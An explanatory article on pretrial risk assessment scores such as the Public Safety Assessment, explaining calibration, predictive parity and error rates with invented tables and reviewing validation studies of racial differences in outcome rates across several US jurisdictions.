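# Whether a pretrial risk score should mean the same thing for every racial group, and what "high risk" should mean

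## How a pretrial risk score is made and what "the same meaning" requires

A pretrial risk assessment is a tool that courts in many parts of the United States use shortly after an arrest. Staff or software enter the person's age, charge and court record, and the tool returns a score. The score summarises how often people with similar records missed a court date or were arrested again while awaiting trial. A judge sees it before deciding whether the person goes home or stays in jail. People disagree about whether a given score should correspond to the same rate of missed dates or arrests in every racial group. They also disagree about what "high risk" should mean. Judges often read those words without learning which event they refer to or how often it happens.

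### The decision before trial

Between arrest and trial, the law presumes a person innocent. The judge can release the person with little more than a duty to return, attach conditions to the release (such as check-ins with a case manager, drug testing, an electronic monitor or an upfront payment), or order detention. Any restriction is based on the risk that the person might flee, skip court or commit a new crime while free. The U.S. Supreme Court has called detention before trial "the carefully limited exception". *About the Public Safety Assessment*, an overview of the main tool used by the national reform initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, treats that principle as one of the interests at stake, along with community safety and court attendance.

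*Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article for criminal defence lawyers in *The Champion*, notes that people can lose a job, a home or custody of their children after 48 hours in jail, and that detention itself makes conviction more likely. In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Pierce County, Washington*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) followed 6,437 felony bookings from 2017 and 2018. About 36% of the people stayed in jail until their cases ended, for an average of 112 days. The rest stayed an average of 10 days, and nearly half of them were released within two days.

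Judges often decide in seconds whether to release someone before trial. Many counties still rely on bail schedules, which set an amount of money for each charge, so people who cannot pay stay in jail. Reformers promoted risk scores as an equally quick replacement that would depend on a person's record rather than their ability to pay.

### From court records to a score

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the best-known of these tools, and its makers publish exactly how it calculates scores. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now managed by Arnold Ventures, developed it in 2013. Researchers tested hundreds of possible predictors using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, and kept nine.

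The tool covers three outcomes separately. "Failure to appear" is a missed hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" is any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. "New violent criminal arrest" is an arrest for a violent offence. Each outcome has its own points, which Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out in full:

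| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
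| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Failures to appear in past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Software adds the points and converts each total to a level from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, levels 1 to 6 correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 points. For new arrest, they correspond to 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13 points. The violence scale also has six levels, but the tool reduces them to a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at 4 points or more.

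In an invented case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He already has a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year, and he has never served a sentence. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. The total of 4 puts him at level 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 each for the conviction and the missed date. The total of 7 puts him at level 5. On the violence scale, he gets 2 points and no flag. If he had been 23, with everything else unchanged, he would have been at level 4 for new arrest.

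The score does not use race. DeMichele and colleagues explain that the designers also left out ethnicity, sex, housing, schooling and employment to lower the chance of skewed predictions for poorer people and people of color. Every factor comes from court and criminal history records, so nobody needs to interview the arrested person.

Leaving race out of a risk score does not guarantee that the score means the same thing for every racial group. Groups may differ in how often their members have pending charges or old convictions, and people with the same record may have different rates of new arrests depending on their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) show in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a scoring rule can be biased between groups even if it has no access to a person's group. The only way to tell whether a rule is biased is to count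 outcomes separately for each group.

The PSA is widely used, and its use is still growing. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and another 148 counties and cities, including Los Angeles County, Cook County in Illinois and Harris County in Texas. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that New Mexico had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. Courts run the PSA hundreds of thousands of times a year. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the number of defendants assessed each year with any pretrial tool at more than one million.

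### From a score to release conditions

A risk level by itself is only a rank. To learn what it stands for, a court has to count what released people at that level went on to do. The Montana courts publish these results in the table their judges use, the *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026). In cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who stayed free of a new arrest fell from 90% at level 1 to 82%, 75%, 62%, 57% and 46% at level 6. The share who avoided a warrant for missing court fell from 93% at level 1 to 49% at level 6.

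A table matches each combination of the two levels to one of three suggested sets of conditions. The man in the example, at level 4 for failure to appear and level 5 for new arrest, falls in the middle set: reminders of court dates, at least one check-in a month, and any other conditions the judge adds for his case. The judge may depart from the table.

The same man's score would correspond to a different arrest rate elsewhere. In Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix*, people at level 5 for new arrest have a 74% chance of staying arrest-free, compared with 57% in Montana. At level 6, the figures are 70% and 46%. Boone County's highest level has a lower arrest rate than Montana's level 4. A court that has just adopted the tool does not know its own rates, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*.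 The sample tables available to such courts use national figures from the tool's development until local data exist.

The tables deliberately omit detention. In the PSA's first years, courts paired it with a framework that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Arnold Ventures dropped that framework in 2018, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research now tells courts in *Responsible Use of the PSA* that scores alone should not determine whether someone is detained. A judge is supposed to decide on release or detention under state and federal law, after a hearing, and to use the table only for people who will be released. In Montana's guide, the judge first orders release, unless the charge is a capital one, and then picks conditions.

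In practice, a tool's output can affect whether someone is released. In Montana, a "yes" on the violence flag is one of the circumstances in which a judge may add a secured financial condition, which requires the person to pay before leaving jail. Someone who cannot raise the money stays there. Some other tools print a recommendation against release on the report itself. So it matters what a risk level or label means, and whether it means the same thing for everyone.

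### Equal outcome rates, on an invented table

An example with made-up numbers makes the statistical terms in this debate easier to follow. Suppose a court has released 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and scored all of them on a scale from 1 to 6. The outcome is any new arrest before trial.

| Level | Group A: people | Group A: new arrests | Group B: people | Group B: new arrests | Outcome rate in A | Outcome rate in B |
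|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 240 | 36 | 120 | 18 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 180 | 36 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 140 | 42 | 220 | 66 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 80 | 32 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 180 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 300 | 20% | 30% |

The **outcome rate by level** is the share of released people at one level who had the outcome. At level 4 in group A, it is 42 out of 140, or 30%. The rate covers only released people because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

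The **base rate** is the share of a whole group with the outcome. It is 20% in group A and 30% in group B. The rates differ only because a larger share of group B is at the upper score levels.

A score has the **same meaning** across groups when every level has the same outcome rate in each of them. In symbols, for every level *s*:

P(outcome | level *s*, group A) = P(outcome | level *s*, group B)

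The table meets this condition on all six rows, despite the unequal base rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls the condition "calibration", and the psychologists and educators who design tests call a score that meets it free from predictive bias. The condition compares the groups only with each other, so a tool whose six levels all had an outcome rate of 25% in both groups would satisfy it but be useless.

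**Calibration within groups** is stricter. It requires the score to come with a stated probability, and the outcome rate in each group to equal that probability. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as asking that scores "mean what they claim to mean". The invented tool passes if the court's report gives the six levels as 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. If the court instead copies its figures from another county and prints 30 percent beside level 6, the printed figure is too low by 20 percentage points for both groups, because half of the people at that level in each group are arrested again. The score still means the same thing across groups, but it is no longer calibrated within them. The gap between the rates at level 6 in Montana and Boone County shows how easily a borrowed figure could mislead.

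Courts often work with labels as well as levels, and a label needs a **cutoff**, the level at which it begins. **Predictive parity** is the same-meaning condition applied to a label: among people whom the court calls high risk, the outcome rate is equal in every group. The two error rates start from the other end, with what people did. The **false positive rate** is the share labelled high risk among people who would not have the outcome. The **false negative rate** is the share not labelled high risk among people who would. With the same 2,000 people, the figures for two possible cutoffs are:

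| | Cutoff at level 4: A | Cutoff at level 4: B | Cutoff at level 5: A | Cutoff at level 5: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled "high risk" | 260 | 600 | 120 | 380 |
| Outcome rate among them | 36% | 39% | 43% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 52% | 9% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 53% | 21% | 74% | 43% |

With the cutoff at level 4, the label covers 260 people in group A, of whom 94 (36%) had a new arrest, and 600 in group B, of whom 236 (39%) did. Predictive parity therefore fails slightly, even though the two groups' arrest rates match at every level. Chouldechova explains that this happens because groups can be spread differently over the levels inside a label. In group B, 380 of the 600 labelled people are at level 5 or 6, compared with 120 of the 260 in group A. The gap is small in this example, but a broad label can hide a larger one.

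The error rates differ much more between the groups. Of the 800 people in group A with no new arrest, 166 (21%) were labeled high risk, compared with 364 of 700 (52%) in group B. The opposite error was more common in group A, where 106 of the 200 people with a new arrest (53%) were not labeled high risk, compared with 64 of 300 (21%) in group B. Moving the cutoff to level 5 changes all of these figures but not the outcome rate at each level. Many critics and defenders of these tools disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves when each level means the same thing for both groups.

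Terminology varies among writers, which causes some confusion. The Champion, for instance, uses "predictive parity" for equal outcome rates at a given score, the condition Chouldechova calls calibration.

### What deserves the word "high"

These comparisons don't determine where "high risk" should begin. Designers choose the cutoffs, and the label then marks a group as riskier than the groups below it, though its actual rate of new arrest could be almost anything. In the invented table, a cutoff at level 4 applies the label to everyone at that level, even though 70% of them had no new arrest.

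Suppose the court keeps the same 2,000 people at the same levels but counts only arrests for violence, and that these are a tenth as common. The outcome rates now run from 1% at level 1 to 5% at level 6. They are still the same in both groups, so the score means the same thing for everyone. Yet with the cutoff at level 4, about 96 of every 100 people labelled "high risk" in either group have no violent arrest. A judge who took the label to mean that violence was likely would be badly and equally wrong about both groups.

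The real figures for the PSA's violence flag are higher than that, but still low. The Champion reports that between 8.6% and 11% of flagged people were arrested on a violent charge within six months of release, so about nine in ten were not. This is largely because such arrests are rare. Pollanen puts the base rate of arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5% in most jurisdictions, compared with 20% to 30% for arrests of any kind. At rates that low, a flag of ordinary accuracy will mostly pick out people who are not arrested for violence, even if it is equally accurate for every race.

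A risk level can also be accurately called "high risk" while meaning different things for different racial groups. If 60% of group A and 80% of group B at the top level fled before trial, few people would object to calling either rate high.

The meaning of "high risk" depends as much on which outcome is predicted as on how often it happens. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* asks courts not to colour any cell of their tables red, on the ground that even the highest scorers are more likely to succeed than to fail. In Montana's latest counts, however, 51% of people at level 6 had a warrant for missing court and 54% had a new arrest. Those rates are high by most standards, but they cover missed hearings and arrests for any offence, including those that police handle with a citation. The PSA at least scores its three outcomes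 separately. Many other tools combine missed court dates and arrests into one score, so a judge who reads "high risk" cannot tell whether the person is likely to miss a hearing or to hurt someone.

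## How outcome rates at the same score differ by race in practice

Researchers have compared the PSA's performance by race in at least ten places. Where they published rates for each score level, most gaps between groups were a few percentage points or smaller. But in one South Dakota county, Native American defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score missed court more than three times as often as white defendants with the same score.

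### Counting, then fitting a model

In a validation study, researchers sort released people by level and race and work out the share in each cell who had the outcome. Even if a score has the same meaning in both groups, the observed rates will rarely match exactly. Some cells hold only a few dozen people, and chance alone will push their rates apart. So researchers also fit a logistic regression, a model of how the odds of an outcome change with a person's characteristics. (The odds are the number of people with the outcome for each person without it, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25.) The model has four parts:

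log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × group + *d* × score × group

"Group" is 0 for one racial group and 1 for the other. On a graph, the first group's line starts at *a* and rises by *b* with each level, while the second group's line starts at *a* + *c* and rises by *b* + *d*. If the model fits the data well, the score means the same thing in both groups when *c* and *d* are both zero.

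When *d* is zero and *c* is not, the groups differ in intercept. Their lines are parallel, and one group has a higher outcome rate at every level. When *d* is not zero, the groups differ in slope, so an extra level adds more risk in one group than in the other, and the gap between them changes with the level. The lines can cross, so that one group has the higher rate at low scores and the other has the higher rate at high scores.

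Researchers usually fit the model in stages: race alone, score alone, both together, and finally both with their interaction. Many use the phrase "differential prediction" only for a significant interaction, which means that the slope relating score to arrest differs by race. A study can therefore report no differential prediction even though one group has a higher arrest rate at every score level.

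Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a gap. A gap of half a percentage point can be significant with 100,000 cases, while a gap of ten points can be nonsignificant with 500.

### Why equal AUC does not show the same meaning

Most validation studies also report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Researchers in this field commonly call values below 0.55 poor, 0.55 to 0.63 fair, 0.64 to 0.70 good and anything higher excellent.

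The AUC measures how well a score ranks people inside one group. Two groups can have the same AUC while their scores correspond to quite different rates, as in this invented case of a tool with two levels:

| Level | Group C: people | Group C: with outcome | Group C: rate | Group D: people | Group D: with outcome | Group D: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 11% | 80 | 20 | 25% |
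| High | 110 | 30 | 27% | 120 | 60 | 50% |

In both groups, three-quarters of the people with the outcome had a high score, as did half of those without it, so the AUC is 0.625 in each. Yet people with low scores in group D had almost the same outcome rate as people with high scores in group C.

Two racial groups can have different AUCs even if each score level has the same outcome rate in both, so unequal AUCs prove little. If nearly everyone in one group has the same score, the tool can hardly rank them, and that group's AUC will be close to 0.5. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, report AUCs for each race but do not infer racial bias from the differences, relying on the regression instead.

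### Pennington County

Native American people make up about 10% of Pennington County's population and about half of its jail population. The county began using the PSA in 2018 as part of an effort to reduce both the number of people in jail and that imbalance. Zottola and colleagues studied 4,570 cases from June 2018 to the end of 2021 in which the defendant went home on personal recognizance, a promise to return to court that requires no bail money. Of these, 2,876 involved Native American defendants and 1,454 involved white defendants. Other groups were too small to analyse, and the county had not recorded violent arrests consistently enough to test the PSA's scale for violent arrest.

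The study gives the share of people who succeeded at each level. Turned around into outcome rates, the figures are:

| Level | Missed court: white | Missed court: Native American | New arrest: white | New arrest: Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 56.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 44.0% | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 39.5% | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 32.7% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
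| 5 | 37.6% | 44.8% | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 51.6% |

At level 1 for failure to appear, 84.2% of white defendants came to all their hearings, but 43.3% of Native American defendants did. At level 6, the figures were 53.3% and 59.7%. White defendants missed court more often as their scores rose, which is how the scale should work, but among Native American defendants, those with the lowest score missed court most often.

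None of this is visible in the figures for the whole sample. Overall, 67.1% of people at level 1 and 58.6% at level 6 appeared in court, so the tool looks weak but still seems to rank risk in the right order. However, the level 1 figure is 17 points too low for white defendants and 24 points too high for Native American defendants, so a judge who relied on it would be misled about nearly everyone at that level.

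The regression shows the same pattern. Each additional level multiplied a white defendant's odds of missing court by 1.36. For Native American defendants the multiplier was about 0.94, so the odds fell slightly. The AUC was 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native American defendants, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

The new-arrest scale did much better. Arrest rates generally rose with the score in both groups, and the slopes did not differ significantly, so Zottola and colleagues report no differential prediction. This does not show that the score meant the same thing for both groups, because Native American defendants had the higher arrest rate at five of the six levels, by between 2 and 9 percentage points. In a model with score and race but no interaction, their odds of a new arrest were 18% higher than those of white defendants with the same score. If there were no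 real gap, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. This difference in intercept is small compared with the gap in missed court dates.

One serious weakness of the records behind these numbers is that staff could enter only the first type of failure in each case. Someone arrested in the second week who then missed a hearing in the fourth counts only as arrested. This lowers the recorded rate of missed court dates most where arrests are common, which tends to be among high scorers, because the two scales share several factors. It may have helped to turn the Native American slope downwards, but it does much less to explain the gap at level 1, where the rates of missed court dates were 57% in about 200 Native American cases and 16% in about 270 white cases. Those are far too many cases for chance to produce such a gap.

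The totals raise another doubt. The county recorded 1,700 cases with a missed court date and 1,697 with a new arrest. If no case could have both, about three-quarters of the 4,570 cases ended in one or the other. That would contradict the study's own summary, in which about two-thirds of people had neither.

Zottola and colleagues also had no release dates or case-closing dates, so they could not adjust for how long each person was free. Their sample is less than a quarter of the 20,326 cases they started with. It leaves out 8,320 cases that were still open. It also leaves out 2,956 in which the court set bail, because the data did not show who had paid and gone home. Part of the period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when courts and police may have recorded fewer failures. The Pennington figures are good evidence that the failure-to-appear score misled the court about the people in this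 sample, but weaker evidence about the exact rates.

### What a "yes" or "no" leaves out

Zottola and colleagues list eight earlier PSA studies that tested for differential prediction by race. Five found it on the failure-to-appear scale, in Kentucky, Fulton County in Georgia, McLean and Kane counties in Illinois, and Lucas County in Ohio. Three found it on the new-arrest scale, in Fulton and Kane counties and in Harris County, Texas. The studies of Pierce and Thurston counties in Washington did not find it on either scale, and no study found it for violent arrests.

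So six of the eight studies found a difference somewhere. The list does not say which group had the higher rate or by how much, and the original figures from Kentucky show how much that matters. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *The Public Safety Assessment*, analysed 164,597 cases from 2013 and 2014 in which the person was released. Their outcome rates were:

| Level | Missed court: Black | Missed court: white | New arrest: Black | New arrest: white | Violent arrest: Black | Violent arrest: white |
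|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Kentucky gets a "yes" for failure to appear, as does Pennington County. The slope is flatter for Black defendants, and at level 1 they missed court at a rate 4.7 points higher than white defendants. But from level 3 upwards, the two groups are never more than 1.4 points apart, and both groups' rates rise at every step. A Kentucky judge could read most of the scale the same way for either group, though doing so in Pennington County would have been a bad mistake.

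Kentucky is marked "no" for violent arrests because the slopes did not differ significantly by race. But Black defendants had the higher rate at all six levels of the underlying scale, and a white defendant's odds of a violent arrest were about 36% lower than those of a Black defendant with the same score. This is a clear difference in intercept, so the same score did not mean the same thing for both groups. The gaps were only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points because violent arrests were rare in both groups, but they were large relative to the rates themselves. At level 1, the Black rate was about twice the white rate.

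For new arrests of any kind, by contrast, white defendants had slightly higher rates at every level, with the widest gap, 2.5 points, at level 3. The AUCs for this scale were almost the same, 0.66 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, and did not reflect this gap. At the same score in this state, then, Black defendants had higher rates of violent arrest and white defendants had higher rates of arrest overall, so the PSA did not consistently "overrate" or "underrate" Black defendants.

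The Fulton County results show that a "yes" can depend on the statistical threshold. In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) scored 20,209 people released there after bookings in 2017 and 2018, before the county used the PSA, so no judge had seen the scores. They decided in advance to count a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. Chance would produce the slope difference for failure to appear about 17 times in a thousand, so they reported no difference in slope for that outcome, although it appears as a "yes" in the Pennington list.

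Their one significant interaction was for new arrests. The fitted curves give white people at level 6 a 60% chance of a new arrest, compared with 50% for people of color, a category that covers everyone the county did not record as white only. In the actual counts, about half of each group was arrested. The curve fitted across all six levels overshot the rate for white people at level 6, where only 13 had a new arrest. A court that looked only at the regression would conclude, without support from the counts, that level 6 means something different for white people.

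The Fulton study describes this result as the scale "overpredicting" arrests for white people, but that word is misleading. The curves suggest that, at the upper levels, white people are arrested more often than others with the same score, which would mean the score understates their risk by comparison.

As in Kentucky, the slope of Fulton's violence scale did not differ significantly by race, but the intercept did. White people's odds of a violent arrest were about 33% lower than those of people of color with the same score, a highly statistically significant difference.

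### A different tool in Indiana

Similar gaps occur with tools other than the PSA. Indiana courts use the Indiana Risk Assessment System's Pretrial Assessment Tool (IRAS-PAT), which has seven items and a total score from 0 to 9. Unlike the PSA, it includes employment, housing and drug use. It labels a total of 0 to 2 low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 or more high. Lowder, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in the Predictive Accuracy of IRAS-PAT Assessments*, followed 1,408 Black and 5,511 white defendants in 12 counties until their cases ended.

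The two groups looked alike on average. Their mean scores were 3.52 and 3.48, and about 29% of Black and 30% of white defendants went back to jail on some arrest before their cases closed. The labels still meant different things:

| Label | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: white | New offence: Black | New offence: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.8% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| Moderate | 30.4% | 34.5% | 19.2% | 20.9% |
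| High | 40.2% | 50.2% | 29.2% | 31.3% |

"Any arrest" covers every new booking into jail, and the last two columns count only bookings on a new charge. Among people labelled high risk, the rate of any arrest was 10 points lower for Black defendants, so predictive parity failed. Among those labelled low risk, it was 7 points higher for Black defendants. These gaps appeared even though base rates and average scores were equal. The choice of outcome mattered a good deal, since the gap among people labelled high risk shrank to about 2 points when the outcome was a new offence.

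Part of the gap could arise because each label covers several scores. Among defendants labeled high risk, more than four in ten white defendants scored 7 or above, compared with about three in ten Black defendants. To account for this, Lowder and colleagues matched white to Black defendants on total score, county, age, sex, charges and time in the community. After matching, the slope relating the 0-to-9 score to any arrest no longer differed significantly between the groups, but the racial differences by risk label persisted. The evidence that "high risk" meant something different for Black and white defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence that each point on the scale did.

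For missed court dates, the researchers found no significant difference by race in slope or intercept after adjusting for county and time out of jail before trial. Their earlier study of 3,539 people in five of these counties had found a significant difference, but it disappeared when the sample nearly doubled. This is a reason to treat any single county's result with some caution.

Where slopes differ in these studies, outcome rates usually rise less steeply with the score for Black or Native American defendants than for white defendants. This is true of missed court dates in Pennington County and Kentucky, new arrests in Fulton County and any arrest in Indiana. A low score is then less reassuring for a Black or Native American defendant than for a white one, and in some places a high score is less alarming. Possible explanations range from policing to differences in the factors used to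 calculate the score, but these rates alone are not enough to tell which explanations are right.

### Bernalillo County and the limits of small groups

The reversed slope for Native American defendants in Pennington County does not appear everywhere the PSA is used. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, examined 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico's most populous county between 2017 and 2023. Each extra level on the failure-to-appear scale raised the odds of a missed court date by 44% to 48% in all four groups they compared, including 45% in the 1,782 cases with Native American defendants.

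Rates at each level were also similar across races for both missed court and new arrests. One of the few exceptions was at level 2, where Native American defendants had significantly fewer new arrests than white or Hispanic defendants. Severson and Ferguson also cite the similar AUCs as a sign that the tool is "well-calibrated", but the two-level example shows that similar AUCs don't establish calibration. Their comparison of rates by level is much better support for the tool.

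The violence flag is more troubling. It was associated with 2.90 times the odds of a violent arrest for white defendants, 3.01 times for Native American defendants, and 1.96 times for Hispanic defendants, but only 1.37 times for Black defendants. The 99% confidence interval for Black defendants, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.76 to 2.37, which includes 1, the value at which a flag carries no information. On this evidence, a judge in Bernalillo County could not be confident that a flagged Black defendant was more likely to be arrested for violence than an unflagged one.

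It is harder to tell whether the flag really worked less well for Black than for white defendants. The interval for white defendants ran from 2.05 to 4.04, which slightly overlaps the interval for Black defendants, but two estimates can differ by more than chance would explain even when their intervals overlap. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred times. However, this gap is the most striking of several comparisons between groups, and some comparison will usually look striking. The sample had 1,690 cases with Black defendants, and about 6% of them, roughly 108 cases in six years, led to a violent arrest. A court with fewer cases would be unlikely to be able to tell whether the flag worked less well for one group.

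In their December 2025 statewide study of New Mexico, Severson and colleagues could show that people with higher scores missed court more often, but they could not check whether a given score meant the same thing for each racial group. They received 53,268 cases and could use 10,872 of them, from two judicial districts, mainly because the jail data elsewhere were unreliable. Race was missing for 64.6% of the cases they kept, and the records identified only 78 defendants as Black, an average of 13 for each of the six score levels.

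## Why the same score can carry different outcome rates

Two people with the same risk score have similar totals on a short list of factors, but they may still differ in how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again. When racial groups have different outcome rates at the same score, as in Kentucky and Pennington County, the gap can come from how designers build the score, whom judges release, or how police and courts record what people do after release.

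### Gaps that come from the score itself

A checklist gives a prior conviction the same number of points for everyone, even if a conviction predicts new arrests better in one group than in another. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 released people, that half of each group have a prior conviction, and that the score uses no other factor:

| | Arrest rate in A | Arrest rate in B | Both groups together |
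|---|---|---|---|
| No prior conviction | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Prior conviction | 30% | 24% | 27% |

Both groups have a base rate of 20%, but a conviction triples the arrest rate in group A and raises it by only half in group B. A designer who pools the data will report a 27% arrest rate for the higher score, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. At the lower score, the pooled rate is too high for group A and too low for group B. The arrest rate rises less steeply with the score in group B, which resembles the flatter slopes for Black or Native American defendants in several validation studies.

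Unequal treatment by police or prosecutors can cause this kind of difference. *Bias in estimating predicting probabilities*, an online guide to the statistics of these tools, gives the example of a pending charge. If officials bring heavier charges against Black people for the same conduct, a pending charge is weaker evidence of serious crime when the defendant is Black. A pending charge counts for at least as much as any other factor on the PSA's new-arrest scale.

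Some developers have found such differences in their own data. Mayson's law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) cites two data sets in which past misdemeanor convictions were less predictive of a future serious arrest for people of color than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its tool because their predictive value differed so much by race, although this made the tool less accurate overall.

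A gap can also appear when every factor works the same way in both groups but the score omits a relevant one. Suppose that people without a car miss court 30% of the time and people with a car miss it 10% of the time, whatever their race or score. At level 3, 80% of group A have a car, compared with 40% of group B. The rate of missed court dates at that level is then 14% in group A and 22% in group B. If the score included car ownership, the gap would disappear. With these rates, differences in car ownership could produce a gap of at most 20 percentage points. The 41-point gap at Pennington County's lowest score would require a stronger factor or several factors together.

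Sex is a well-documented example of an omitted factor. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories. The PSA's designers left out sex to avoid skewed predictions, but a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

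Finally, a single score level may cover people with quite different risks. Level 6 on the PSA's new-arrest scale runs from 9 to 13 points. Suppose that in both groups, 40% of people with 9 or 10 points have a new arrest, as do 60% of people with 11 to 13 points. If 80% of group A's level 6 members have 9 or 10 points, but only 40% of group B's do, the new-arrest rate at level 6 is 44% for group A and 52% for group B. Researchers can check for this by comparing the groups at each point total instead of at each level.

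### Outcomes seen only for released people

When judges decide whom to release, they use information about the defendant that the score leaves out. Their decisions can create a gap in outcome rates between two identical groups, or hide a real gap.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people at level 4. In each group, 50 have a 10% chance of a new arrest if released and 50 have a 50% chance, so about 30 of the 100 would have a new arrest if all were released. In group A, judges release everyone, and the observed rate is 30%. In group B, they detain 40 of the 50 riskier people. The 60 released have about 10 new arrests, a rate of 17%. In a validation study, level 4 would appear to overstate the risk of people in group B, although the two groups had the same risk to begin with.

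The distortion depends on how judges choose whom to detain. If they detained people at random, those released would still be a representative sample of everyone at that risk level. But money bail keeps poorer people in jail. If poverty also makes people more likely to miss court, those released will miss court less often than the whole group would have.

Where courts detain many people, the outcome rate among those released can differ greatly from the rate if everyone were free. If 20% of the people released at some score level had the outcome, and courts had detained 36% of everyone at that level (the overall detention rate in Pierce County), the rate with everyone free could be anywhere from 13% to 49%. The lower figure assumes that none of the detained people would have had the outcome, and the higher one assumes that all of them would have. The true rate is probably well inside that range,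 but narrowing it requires more than the released people's records.

The research organisation MDRC, in *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2020), suggests that differences between judges might provide a partial check. If a court assigns cases to judges at random and one judge releases nearly everyone at level 4, that judge's cases show roughly what would happen if every judge did the same. MDRC adds that there may be no way to test fully for the problem.

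How long people are free before their case ends also matters. With a steady 3% chance of a new arrest each month, about 11% of people will be rearrested within four months and 22% within eight. If one group's cases take twice as long to close, its outcome rate will be nearly twice as high at the same monthly risk. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) studies racial gaps among people with comparable scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool. It accounts for differences in time free by measuring the time from release to rearrest instead of counting who was arrested before their case ended.

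### Arrest as a measure of crime

Even a complete record of arrests would not be a record of crimes. Leaving aside arrests of innocent people, the two are related as follows:

arrest rate = offending rate × share of offenders whom police arrest

Suppose that in both groups, 20% of the people with a given score commit a crime. If police arrest half of the offenders in group A and 30% of those in group B, the arrest rates are 10% and 6%. A researcher who counts arrests would conclude that the score means different things for the two groups, even though they offend at the same rate. Now suppose police arrest the same shares of offenders, but both groups have an arrest rate of 10%. The score would seem to mean the same thing for both groups, but the offending rates would be 20% in group A and 33% in group B.

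When people with the same score are arrested at the same rate in two racial groups, they also offend at the same rate only if police arrest the same share of offenders in both groups. Otherwise, designers who equalise one set of rates will make the other unequal.

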